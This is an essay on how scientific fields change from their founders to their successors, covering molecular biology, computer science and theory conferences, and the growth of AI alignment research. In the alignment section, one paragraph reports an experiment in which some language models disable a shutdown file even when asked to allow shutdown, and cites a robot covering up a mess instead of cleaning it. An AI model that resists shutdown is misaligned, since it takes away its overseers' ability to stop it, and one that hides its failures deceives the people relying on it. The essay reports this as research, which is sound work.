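Brenner drew a similar lesson in a 1994 recording, Web of Stories' *Scientific progress*. In the 1960s, he and his colleagues had believed that they had solved the problems of molecular biology in outline and that the rest was routine. But routine work, he said, "generates its important problems which you don't see". His example was the copying of DNA. By his estimate, biologists had thought this problem solved at least ten times. Once they knew that the two strands separate and each serves as a template, they wanted to know which molecules do the copying. Then they found that adding the right bases was not enough, because the cell also needs a way to correct mistakes.

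Brenner did not regret leaving. He thought the founders had been right, "if arrogant", to decide that such work was not for them, and expected small groups of specialists to carry it on. He also compared the founders to early Christians, whose faith must have been exciting when they were few and dull once everybody had converted. Stent similarly wrote that success had killed romantic molecular biology by turning it into a mass movement, with no place for Delbrück's "snobby little Phage Church". Some founders may therefore have left because they disliked crowds, even if the field still had plenty of important problems.

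### Other founders

Most of this history comes from people who knew Delbrück or Crick, and it looks different if one counts other people as founders. Olby distinguishes two conceptions of molecular biology. Warren Weaver, who directed the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences programme, used the term in 1938 for a broad effort to study the smallest structures in living things with new instruments. From the 1950s it came to mean the narrower study of how DNA carries information and specifies proteins.

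Under the broad definition of molecular biology, William Astbury of the University of Leeds was a founder. In the 1930s he used X-rays to study keratin, the protein in wool, and proposed a structure that explained why it stretches and shrinks. He also speculated about how genes copy themselves, but his work on wool was as tractable as anything the phage group's successors did.

*Chromosome replication, cell growth, division and shape* credits the revolution in biology to two groups that hardly exchanged information, one led by Delbrück and the other by the biochemist Arthur Kornberg. Kornberg's department at Stanford, which included Berg and Hogness, taught a strict method. In *One must reconstitute the functions of interest from purified proteins*, a student who arrived in 1963 recalls that the title was the department's creed and that the department did not even own a microscope. This training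 was close to what Kuhn called a narrow and rigid education, but it was good preparation for recombinant DNA work, because joining pieces of DNA in a test tube requires purified enzymes and people who know how to handle them.

The romantics could also be narrow. Stent remembered learning from the phage group that there was no point in reading work by outsiders. At Cold Spring Harbor in the summer of 1948, Rollin Hotchkiss spoke about the evidence from Oswald Avery's laboratory that genes are made of DNA. His talk made little impression even on the people who most wanted to know what a gene was. Stent thought this was because biologists then saw DNA as a monotonous molecule, always the same, and could not imagine how it might carry information.

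The founders may also have been less independent than their memoirs suggest. According to *How to produce 'marketable and profitable results for the company'*, the Rockefeller Foundation paid for early molecular biology to turn biologists' attention to the fundamental particles of life. If so, a funder's preferences helped decide which bold projects went ahead. But in a 1982 reappraisal, the historian Pnina Abir-Am argued that the foundation had received too much credit for the field's rise.

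Stent wrote *Waiting for the Paradox* to introduce a book he helped edit, a collection of essays for Delbrück's sixtieth birthday. People writing for such an occasion are likely to make a shared past sound grander than it was, and Delbrück thought Stent overemphasized the paradox. Documents from before anyone knew the outcome, such as Crick's 1966 lectures, are more reliable evidence of what the founders wanted.

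### Which mechanism fits best

The changing supply of problems fits this case best among the mechanisms that might make successors more cautious, as Stent's career shows. Stent, who learned his trade from Delbrück, joined the phage group to look for new laws of physics, at a time when it had few jobs to offer. In the 1960s, still a molecular biologist, he asked whether bacteria begin to translate an RNA message into protein before they have finished making the message. If they do, the RNA should grow by three units for every amino acid added to the protein, because three units of RNA specify one amino acid. His laboratory measured 43 RNA units and 15 amino acids a second, a ratio of about 2.9. Stent considered this idea his most significant contribution to molecular biology, and it is a good example of puzzle-solving.

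His questions became smaller although the date he entered the field had not changed, so something else must have caused it. The cause may have been his experience rather than the state of the field, but Delbrück and Crick were still seeking out unsettled subjects at his age or older.

New instruments, purified enzymes and unexplained results kept creating new problems, however, and people who had trained in the mature field recognized large questions when they came across them. This counts against the idea that training destroys the ability to see such questions. We can learn much less about rewards from this case, because these sources rarely follow anyone whose career failed.

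Selection probably explains some of the rest, because some people who preferred unsettled fields left once this one settled. Successors could leave too. *What Happened to Molecular Biology?* (Rheinberger, 2008) describes how molecular biology eventually dissolved as a separate discipline. *Academic and molecular matrices* recounts how researchers in other disciplines took up recombinant DNA from the mid-1970s, and how human geneticists used it to look for the genes behind hereditary diseases. A historian who looked for bold successors only among people who still called themselves molecular biologists would miss many of them.

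## Computer science from its founders to an established discipline

Computer science began with a machine that people from several disciplines wanted to use in different ways, whereas the founders of molecular biology began with a question and then looked for an organism to study. Because the founders of computer science never agreed on what their questions were, it is harder to say whether their successors chose smaller ones.

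### A machine before a subject

Alan Turing, a mathematician, described an imaginary computing machine in 1936 to settle a problem in logic. A year later Claude Shannon showed in a master's thesis that the algebra of logic describes electrical switching circuits. In the 1940s the engineer J. Presper Eckert and the physicist John Mauchly built ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables for the US Army.

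Regular training came later. Purdue University opened the first computer science department in the United States in 1962, and Stanford followed in 1965, around the time American universities awarded their first doctorates in the subject. In 1968 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society, published Curriculum 68, a model degree programme of 22 courses, with artificial intelligence (AI) listed last. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, argued in a lecture that year that the subject needed more engineering and laboratory work.

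Computer scientists also came to judge one another mainly through conferences, where a committee reads the submissions and accepts a small share. The two leading theory conferences are FOCS, founded in 1960, and STOC, founded in 1969. The encyclopedia article *Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science* cites a 1984 account that listed regular attendance at both as one of the defining characteristics of theoretical computer scientists.

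The historian Michael Mahoney described a discipline by its agenda, meaning what its members agree needs doing, which problems matter most and what counts as a solution. In his account, early computing had several agendas, because logicians, electrical engineers and linguists each brought their own. Matti Tedre's *The Science of Computing* (2014) follows the resulting arguments over whether computing is mathematics, engineering or an empirical science. In 1967, for example, Allen Newell, Alan Perlis and Herbert Simon wrote to *Science* that computer science studies computers, as botany studies plants. Others thought its subject was the algorithm, a step-by-step procedure that exists independently of any machine.

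Nathan Ensmenger argues in *The Computer Boys Take Over* (2010) that the algorithm gave the new departments a theoretical subject that other academics could respect, while employers complained that graduates lacked practical skills. If he is right, professionalization pushed part of the field towards abstract questions. These histories don't measure how large anyone's questions were, but they show that the answer depends on who is judging, since a proof that a logician considers a breakthrough may look like a detail to someone who builds computers.

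### The Dartmouth group

AI had a clearer beginning. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation, which had also funded early molecular biology, to support a summer meeting at Dartmouth College. They proposed to start from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. At the meeting in 1956, Newell and Simon presented a program that proved theorems in logic. McCarthy and Minsky had doctorates in mathematics, Simon had one in political science, and Rochester was an engineer at IBM.

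Fleck (1982), in *Development and Establishment in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on Griffith and Mullins's work on scientific groups to examine how a small establishment came to shape AI research. Minsky at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), McCarthy at MIT and then Stanford, and Newell and Simon at what is now Carnegie Mellon University had access to expensive computers and money from ARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Their students later filled many of the new posts. This pattern resembles Mullins's cluster stage, but with three or four centres instead of one.

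Early AI, however, had nothing like the treaty that made the phage group's results comparable. Fleck pointed out that intelligence is not a well-defined goal, so each group tended to have its own implicit definition. One laboratory's chess program and another's algebra program could both count as progress, but nobody could say which had brought the field closer to its aim.

McCarthy questioned how much sociology can explain. In *An other try at reviewing the question of Artificial Intelligence* (1988), a draft review of the book that reprinted Fleck's chapter, he accepted that science is partly a social activity that depends on institutions and on researchers' ideology. But he also asked why an idea appeared when it did. The answer may lie in the available technology, since nobody, however bold, could have tested a theorem-proving program in 1936.

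### From general intelligence to test scores

Nils Nilsson joined the Stanford Research Institute in 1961 and worked on Shakey, an early mobile robot. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) complained that AI researchers had turned away from their main goal, programs with the general problem-solving abilities of humans. They were instead building what he called performance programs, which were highly competent in one specialized area. MYCIN, a performance program from the 1970s, recommended treatments for blood infections but could do nothing else.

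Others described a similar division of labour without complaint. In 1996 a survey by Jon Doyle and others divided AI into ten areas, such as multiagent systems and cognitive modelling. In *Challenge Problems for Artificial Intelligence*, Selman, Brooks and colleagues (1996) observed that textbooks often discussed big questions, such as how to reason with uncertainty, but that it was harder to find ambitious, concrete problems that were "not so open-ended". Nilsson was on their panel, so he evidently saw no conflict between wanting general intelligence and wanting well-defined problems.

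Some researchers already had such problems. From the 1980s the US defence department's research agency, by then called DARPA, paid several teams to work on speech recognition and tested their systems on the same recordings. Much as the phage treaty had done for Delbrück's group, these shared tests, or benchmarks, narrowed what everyone in AI worked on but also let researchers tell whether a new method was better than an old one.

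The best reply to Nilsson rests on benchmarks. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in an image-labelling competition. It made errors on 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next-best team. Many researchers in computer vision had dismissed neural networks, and a committee judging the idea in advance might well have rejected it. The result changed those researchers' minds within months. Five years later researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and tested it mainly on translation. Work on a narrow, measurable task thus contributed directly to much more general systems.

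But benchmarks did more to identify good methods than to produce them. Hinton had worked on neural networks since the 1970s, including long periods when they did poorly on the accepted tests. Language models became general largely because researchers trained them to predict text of every kind, which isn't a specialized task in Nilsson's sense. Histories of founders tend to leave out failures, and histories of AI likewise tend to leave out benchmark results that didn't lead to further advances.

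Nilsson also predicted that AI was about to return to general programs, which would use specialized ones as tools, much as people do. He was right that general programs would work this way, since current language models use search engines, calculators and other software, but the change took much longer than his phrase "now at the beginning of another transition" suggests.

This history gives little support to the idea that later AI researchers had lost the ability to pursue the founders' goal. Krizhevsky and Sutskever were students working with Hinton, who had finished his doctorate in 1978. Packalen and Bhattacharya found the same pairing of newcomer and veteran in biomedicine. Many people who had spent years on narrow tasks moved to general systems once those systems began to work.

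### Hard proofs and new concepts

Theoretical computer scientists, who study what computers can and cannot do efficiently, have no benchmark for a good question. A committee can check a proof and see that it was difficult, but it may take decades to find out whether a new definition matters. A post on Geomblog (2004) suggested that reviewers from outside an area undervalue elegant proofs because they don't know how hard it was to find such a simple argument.

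By 2008 this had become a public dispute. Aaronson published *Statement on conceptual contributions in theory*, a protest signed by ten theorists. They complained that conference committees gave little weight to conceptual contributions, such as a new problem or a new way of modelling an old one, and treated technical simplicity as a drawback. They argued that a good concept soon seems obvious, and reviewers forget that it wasn't obvious before they read the paper. A commenter on the blog Computational Complexity (2008) added that the first proofs about a new definition are often simple because nobody has tried to prove anything about it before.

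The signers' best example was a paper by Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff that introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Oded Goldreich, another signer, recalled in the comments on Aaronson's post that committees had rejected it three times for no good reason. Paul Beame, who had seen the drafts as a graduate student, remembered that the rejected versions lacked important material. Goldreich disagreed, saying the basic concepts were there from the start. The rejections were in the early 1980s, so committees were turning down conceptual papers well before the period the protest was about.

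The mathematician Gil Kalai saw no evidence that the balance had shifted, and suggested that important new concepts might be harder to find as a subject matures. Salil Vadhan, one of the signers, conceded that they had only impressions and no statistics. A pseudonymous commenter objected that when many people are stuck on a hard problem, someone can change its definition, keep its name and solve the easier version. Proposing a new concept can therefore be more tractable and less bold than attempting a difficult proof, so neither side of this dispute corresponds neatly to founders or to successors.

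Several people blamed a shortage of conference places. A commenter named Piotr pointed out that submissions to STOC and FOCS had risen sharply in ten years while the number of accepted papers had stayed flat or fallen. A paper that solves a known problem is obviously valuable, but most new models come to nothing, so a committee with few places will choose the safer paper. Aaronson agreed and suggested accepting 100 or 120 papers instead of about 80. Vadhan objected that a larger programme would need parallel sessions, so people would hear fewer talks outside their own specialties. Arora (2013), in *Thoughts on Paper Publishing in the Digital Age*, similarly argued that accepting only 5 per cent of papers forces journal editors to avoid risks.

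In *What's wrong with STOC/FOCS?*, Goldreich (2009) thought the cause was competition. Reviewers find it easier to assess and argue about the difficulty of a proof than the importance of an idea. On his grading scale, committees often accepted papers that scored 6 or 7 for difficulty and 3 or 4 for their conceptual message, but rarely those that scored 4 for difficulty and 7 for their message. He came to regard the two conferences as a contest for promotion and, as a full professor, tentatively decided to stop submitting unless a co-author needed the credit. Few people without a permanent post could risk making that decision.

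### A conference for concepts

Andrew Yao started a conference, Innovations in Computer Science (ICS), in Beijing in January 2010. The organizers asked for work that explored new directions and communicated new concepts. The conference's fourteen-member steering committee included Richard Karp, Michael Rabin and Manuel Blum, who had all helped found the theory of computation.

Sterling (2010), in *Guest Post on ICS 2010 (1 of 3)*, reported that the talks at ICS 2010 were unusually easy to follow. Sterling had felt less pressure to show a slide of frightening formulas as proof of rigor. Luca Trevisan, another theorist, had worried beforehand that such a conference would penalize necessary, hard and unglamorous technical work. Aaronson proposed dividing the field between the two camps in a parody, *The Two-Conference Solution*.

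The conference survived, and in 2012 it moved to MIT and became Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science (ITCS, *Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science*). But it changed the field less than Goldreich had hoped. He thought the first programme looked very good and somewhat more conceptual, but that its committee had not dealt with the competitive attitudes that worried him. Six years later, in *More on bad attitudes that gain dominance in TOC*, Goldreich (2016) still complained that these attitudes were gaining ground.

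### Counting exploratory papers

Goldreich (2011) had also tried to supply the missing evidence. For *On the status of intellectual values in TOC*, he read the introductions of papers from four STOC conferences. He classified each paper by type, for instance as exploratory or as an attempt on a known open problem. He also noted whether the authors explicitly gave an intellectual motive, such as wanting to understand something, rather than citing better performance or a technical challenge.

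| Share of STOC papers | 1983 | 1991 | 1998 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 70% | 36% | 30% | 30% |
| On a known open problem | 7% | 17% | 40% | 32% |
| Explicit intellectual motive | 43% | 38% | 50% | 21% |

Goldreich was mainly interested in the bottom row. He rejected the explanation that intellectual motives had declined because exploration is more common in a young field, since the two declines happened at different times. Exploration fell before 1991, while explicit intellectual motives became rarer only after 1998. Even among exploratory papers, the share with such a motive fell from 55 per cent in 1983 to 22 per cent in 2007. He preferred an explanation based on Bourdieu, in which a successful field attracts outside attention, competition intensifies, and people turn to measures of achievement that outsiders can compare. He thought a decline of intellectual values in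 Western society had also contributed.

The top row matters more for whether successors choose safer problems. The number of exploratory papers fell from 38 to 23 between 1983 and 2007, even though the total grew from 54 to 77. Most of the drop in their share came in the first eight years, long before the protest of 2008. We would expect this if early explorers had uncovered a stock of good problems and later researchers were working through them. Goldreich himself thought it might take generations to deal with the problems that good exploration uncovers, and that solving them could be just as intellectually satisfying as exploring.

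This is only one person's reading. Goldreich knew which year each paper came from and was testing his own suspicion, and he sampled only twenty papers for 1998. He also looked only at accepted papers, so some of the early drop may reflect what committees rejected. Still, STOC was already fourteen years old in 1983, so a selective conference had not by itself ended exploration.

A change in the available problems therefore best explains the record in theoretical computer science, and a change in rewards probably contributed later. The evidence for a change in people is much weaker. Karp, who helped found complexity theory in the early 1970s, signed the 2008 protest alongside Aaronson, who had finished a doctorate in 2004, so concern about concepts was not confined to one generation. Nobody has checked whether the researchers who wrote exploratory papers in 1983 were working on known open problems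 by 1991. If they were, the newcomers' training can't have been the main cause.

### Building on an unproved assumption

Much of the work that replaced exploration rested on conjectures. One of the most important concerned 3-SAT, a problem about logical formulas made of clauses such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ choices, so trying them all soon becomes impossible as *n* grows.

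In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), the conjecture that for some constant *c* greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with *n* variables needs at least 2^(*cn*) time. If *c* were 0.1, for example, this minimum would double with every ten extra variables. A stronger version, SETH, is roughly the conjecture that no algorithm can do much better than trying every choice on similar problems with longer clauses.

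Theorists rarely know how to prove outright that a problem is hard. It is much easier to prove that a fast algorithm for the problem would also give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, which ETH rules out. The hypothesis thus turned a nearly hopeless kind of question into many tractable ones, as a paradigm does in Kuhn's account of normal science. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), in Computational Complexity, gives several examples. If SETH is true, comparing every pair in a long list of vectors is close to the best possible way to find two at right angles. If ETH is true, the obvious way of searching a network for *k* points that are all linked to one another is also close to the best possible. By 2024 theorists had a subject called fine-grained complexity, which Beame taught to graduate students in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting* (2024).

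In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that ETH is false, and Anthropic released its own soon afterwards. Leaving out a factor that matters less, OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in time:

2^*O*(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))

The *O* hides a constant factor. As *n* grows, log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any positive *c*. But the ratio shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is still about 0.66 when *n* is 2^100, a number with 31 digits. The result therefore matters a great deal for theory, but this algorithm is unlikely to help solve formulas in practice.

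SETH implies ETH, so SETH is false as well. The theorems that assume ETH remain valid, but they no longer give any reason to think the problems they discuss are hard. Fortnow points out that these problems may still be hard. The new algorithm gives no new results for some other famous problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

Theorists knew they were relying on an assumption. William Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) contains notes from about two years earlier on why people believed similar conjectures. One conjecture concerns how quickly a computer can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the difficulty of 15 to 20 other problems depends on it. Gasarch's first reason was that many people had tried and failed to find a much faster method, which he called worth noting but "not mathematical evidence".

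Career incentives may have made such assumptions look safer than they were, since a student could expect steady results from assuming ETH but probably none from trying to refute it. But incentives can't be the whole explanation, because a faster algorithm for 3-SAT would have made its discoverer famous, and many able people looked for one.

Building on a conjecture was not always a mistake. Aaronson, in *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*, reports that OpenAI's release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another assumption on which theorists had based many hardness results. Those results are now more secure. ETH itself, proposed thirty years after the first STOC, was a conceptual contribution that gave a mature field new questions.

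The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) has already led to more ordinary follow-up work. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another a month later.

### When papers become cheap to write

The people who run STOC had begun to prepare for such results before the refutation. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI tools now let people solve important open problems without understanding them or knowing why anyone studies them. The committee feared a flood of papers, many mediocre, and talks by authors who could not answer basic questions about their work. The 2025 and 2026 conferences had each received about 800 submissions. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, perhaps many more, and STOC's public list has 1,665.

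The new rules in the STOC call for papers limit each author to five submissions. Authors must be human, give their names, post their papers publicly and record a 20-to-30-minute video explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject even a technically strong paper because the talk is poor.

These rules reward understanding and clear explanation, which is part of what the 2008 signers wanted. They may also disadvantage newcomers. One of the first people to reply to the 2008 statement asked for anonymous submissions, complaining that reviewers treated famous authors differently, and STOC has now abandoned anonymity. The committee calls its rules experiments, and the conference is not until June 2027.

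The larger change may be in how much a difficult proof is valued. Committees favoured technical difficulty partly because it was scarce and easy to recognize. If an AI system can produce difficult proofs easily, good questions become the scarcer contribution. In *FOCS community survey*, the conference's organizers (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026) ask whether next year's conference should give less weight to solving major open problems and more to new directions, questions and definitions. The survey is open until 4 January 2027.

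If the conferences do change what they accept, that will be a better test than Goldreich's four volumes. Many of the theorists who submitted papers in 2025 will still be submitting in 2028, so anyone can check whether those theorists' papers have become more exploratory.

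## How alignment research has grown and changed in content

Developers build a language model by training a neural network on a huge amount of text and then adjusting it until it gives the kind of answers they want, rather than by programming its behaviour line by line. Nobody can yet reliably tell by inspecting the trained network what it has learned to pursue, so a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently in use. Alignment researchers try to predict how models will behave in use and to make them behave as developers and users intend.

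In one experiment, a model works through a list of mathematics problems after being warned that the computer will shut down before it can finish. The model could disable the file that triggers the shutdown, and some models do, even when asked to allow the shutdown. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how researchers at Google DeepMind investigated whether this was real disobedience. They read the reasoning that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out as it worked, and concluded that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. Once they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

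That was a tractable problem. Many of the field's early researchers worked instead on *agent foundations*, the mathematical and conceptual study of goals, agency and reasoning. They had little choice but to work abstractly, because no AI system of the time could have understood the instructions in the shutdown test.

### From one institute to a specialty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. According to a strategy update (MIRI, 2024), the institute first aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he called the Friendly AI problem. In 2003, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published the paperclip maximizer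 thought experiment, about an AI system that pursues the harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips at the expense of everything else.

Mullins's normal stage, in which scientists are established but unconnected, fits these years poorly. An institute existed before there was much research to coordinate, and its founder had no scientific career to fall back on.

The network stage fits better. From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mainly built communities of people interested in clear thinking and in risks to human survival, and much of the discussion took place on the online forum LessWrong. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's leading researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them into the field. Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* similarly drew scientists into the phage group. But it is hard to name the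 kind of research breakthrough that Mullins thought a network needed. The network's members seem to have stayed because they thought the problem was important, whether or not anyone was solving it.

MIRI made agent foundations its focus in 2013. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned worries about advanced AI into five problems that machine-learning researchers could start on at once. One was how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter. Another was how to stop it from covering up a mess instead of cleaning it. The paper comes close to what Mullins called a programme statement. Also in 2016, the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the research literature, finds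 that the number of publications has risen since 2016, probably in part because deep learning has spread.

*Concrete Problems* appeared in 2016, when the field had no regular training and very few jobs, so its six authors belonged more or less to the founding cohort. As with the phage treaty, early members of the field made its questions more tractable before there were any students to do so.

Clusters then formed in several places at once, as they had in early AI research. DeepMind and OpenAI had safety teams, and in 2021 Amodei, Olah and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Non-profit groups such as Redwood Research also appeared. These employers gave the field regular jobs, which mark the beginning of a specialty in Mullins's scheme. Universities were slower to take an interest. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that most academics considered alignment "very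 fringe" until quite recently, though students there now want to work on it.

### Training at MATS

Because universities were slow to teach the subject, much of the training happens elsewhere. The best-known programme is MATS, which began in 2021 and originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. MATS (2026) describes it as a ten-week, fully funded fellowship with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other organizations. Fellows get $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing. The programme now runs three times a year, and Transformer reports that applications rose about twentyfold in three years.

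MATS resembles Delbrück's summer course at Cold Spring Harbor but is far more selective. *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis that appears to use MATS records, reports 2,203 applicants and 126 offers for summer 2026. Applicants could choose several tracks, and about 76 per cent chose empirical research and 31 per cent theory.

The same analysis gives the formula for scoring applicants to the empirical track. Research skills count for 50 per cent of the score, technical execution for 35 per cent and soft skills for 15 per cent. Mathematics makes up a fifth of technical execution, or 7 per cent of the total. The programme also multiplies the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the available projects, by 0.85 if it is adjacent and by 0.6 if it is distant. If the formula is genuine, a physicist of the kind who joined the phage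 group would start at a disadvantage. But a ten-week programme has good reason to prefer people who can start work at once, and the formula does not apply to the theory track.

Fellows' topics depend on the year and on which supervisors are available. MATS reported that 52 per cent of the final presentations in the winter of 2023–24 featured *interpretability*, the attempt to work out what is going on inside a neural network. At a more recent symposium, MATS grouped six posters under agency, some of them about what it means to be an agent. The founders' questions are still part of newcomers' training, although few newcomers seem to choose them.

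### How many people work in the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. *AI safety* is a broader term than alignment and includes preventing people from misusing AI. McAleese also counted about 500 people in non-technical work such as policy, up from 100. McAleese found organizations through Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated how many staff each had.

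A researcher at CHAI objected that McAleese's count includes only people at organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations, and so misses many who do such work elsewhere, for example at universities. McAleese accepted this point. The researcher added that the list left out many Chinese groups, including some that describe their work as AI safety, and that CHAI had about 18 staff, not the ten listed. The definition of the field makes an even larger difference. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 people work, "in some sense", on adjusting the behaviour of existing models at AI companies, nearly as many as McAleese found in the whole technical field.

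The growth rate is also uncertain. McAleese fitted a curve that rises by 21 per cent a year, but the list has only one staff figure for each organization, so the curve seems to include each group's current staff from the year it opened, as if Google DeepMind had employed 30 safety researchers in 2010. If so, the early field was smaller than the curve shows and has grown faster since.

Most of the field is new, whatever the exact figures. Only 13 of the roughly 70 technical groups on McAleese's list date from before 2020. The active groups listed under agent foundations have eight staff in total, compared with 122 under interpretability, although the 122 includes everyone counted at Anthropic. Two of the three active agent foundations groups, Dovetail Research and Orthogonal, opened in 2022 and 2023, so some late founders still chose the kind of question the field began with.

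### What they publish at conferences

Two counts of conference papers show even faster growth. One covers every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify whether it was about AI safety. The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 101 in 2023 and 999 in 2026, even though NeurIPS 2026 had yet to take place. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3 to 8.3 per cent.

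Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, applied a similar method to ten conferences to show that safety researchers neglect harm to Black people. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of all papers. The two studies' counts overlap and both relied on DeepSeek models, so they may share some errors. But Silva had another company's model repeat part of the work, and its decisions about which papers to keep as candidates matched the first model's for 98 per cent of papers. The growth is far too large for misclassification to explain.

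| Topic | What researchers do | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a network | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as intended | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models withstand deliberately misleading inputs | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | Look for ways to make models misbehave | 286 | 422 |
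| Scalable oversight | Help people judge work that is too hard to check directly | 164 | 113 |
| Agent foundations | Study goals, agency and reasoning in general | 27 | 37 |
| Control | Limit the harm a model could do if it were working against its developers | 9 | 2 |
| All safety papers | | 2,328 | 2,182 |

Interpretability accounts for 28 per cent of the papers in the first count and 35 per cent in the second. Agent foundations accounts for less than 2 per cent in both.

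The counts differ on how the mix of topics has changed. In the first count, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Silva, however, describes a shift from understanding models to attacking and constraining them. Definitions may explain the difference, because Silva put work on the robustness of narrow systems, such as image classifiers, in a separate category, which would have removed many of the early robustness papers. A claim that the field has moved towards or away from some kind of problem can therefore depend on how the field is defined.

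The first count also recorded whether each paper had a link to a dedicated safety organization or funder. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers did. By 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text did, or about 16 per cent. The search missed perhaps a tenth of such links, too few to change the overall pattern. Dedicated organizations publish more papers every year, but researchers outside them account for most of the growth.

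Many recent authors are therefore probably not students of the founders. They may be machine-learning researchers who learned in their own discipline what a good problem looks like and applied that standard to a subject that had become popular. Kuhn thought people who bring unfamiliar methods from other fields were a likely source of new paradigms. But machine-learning researchers who publish safety papers at machine-learning conferences are using methods their audience already knows.

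Growth on this scale can change the mix of research in a field even if nobody changes topic. Suppose ten people in a field of twenty work on agent foundations. If all ten continue while the field grows to 600, their share falls from 50 per cent to less than 2 per cent. An observer might conclude that the field had abandoned its original questions, although all ten were still working on them.

### What conference papers leave out

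Founders of the field often published on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, and many researchers still do. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they avoid conferences, they usually said that they already work with everyone they want to talk to, do not know how to write machine-learning papers, or are too busy. Some also find conferences too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest take about three months, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world".

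A count of conference papers that starts in 2019 therefore misses nearly all of the founders' early work. This makes the small number of agent foundations papers hard to interpret. Control is even rarer at conferences, with nine papers in one count and two in the other, yet several AI companies work on this recent, practical topic. Agent foundations researchers could likewise be active while publishing almost nothing at these conferences.

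Arb Research's reviewers went through every alignment paper on arXiv and every Alignment Forum post from the year, and organized about 800 of them by research agenda. They admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone can already write a paper about. A researcher who spends two years trying to find the right question may publish nothing for them to count.

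Topic is also a poor guide to how ambitious a project is. One interpretability researcher may hope to reverse-engineer an entire network, while another checks whether a known method works on a slightly larger model. Their papers go into the same row of the table. A paper on agent foundations may only make a minor improvement to an existing theorem. To find out whether the problems have become smaller, someone would have to read the papers, as Goldreich did for theoretical computer science, and the forum posts as well.

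### The pragmatic turn in interpretability

*Mechanistic interpretability*, the branch of alignment research that tries to reverse-engineer networks into parts that people can understand, grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's team in this branch, and Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast 80,000 Hours, calls him one of its founding figures. At the end of 2025 the team announced that over the past year it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it called pragmatic interpretability.

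The team had spent most of 2024 on *sparse autoencoders*, networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. The researchers hoped that each feature would match a recognizable idea. They improved how accurately the features reproduced the original activity, but they did not know how much accuracy was enough, or what more of it would let them do. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, said he had not learned much in the first half of that year.

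Researchers learned more about sparse autoencoders once they tested them on specific tasks. They had predicted, for example, that a classifier built from sparse autoencoder features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

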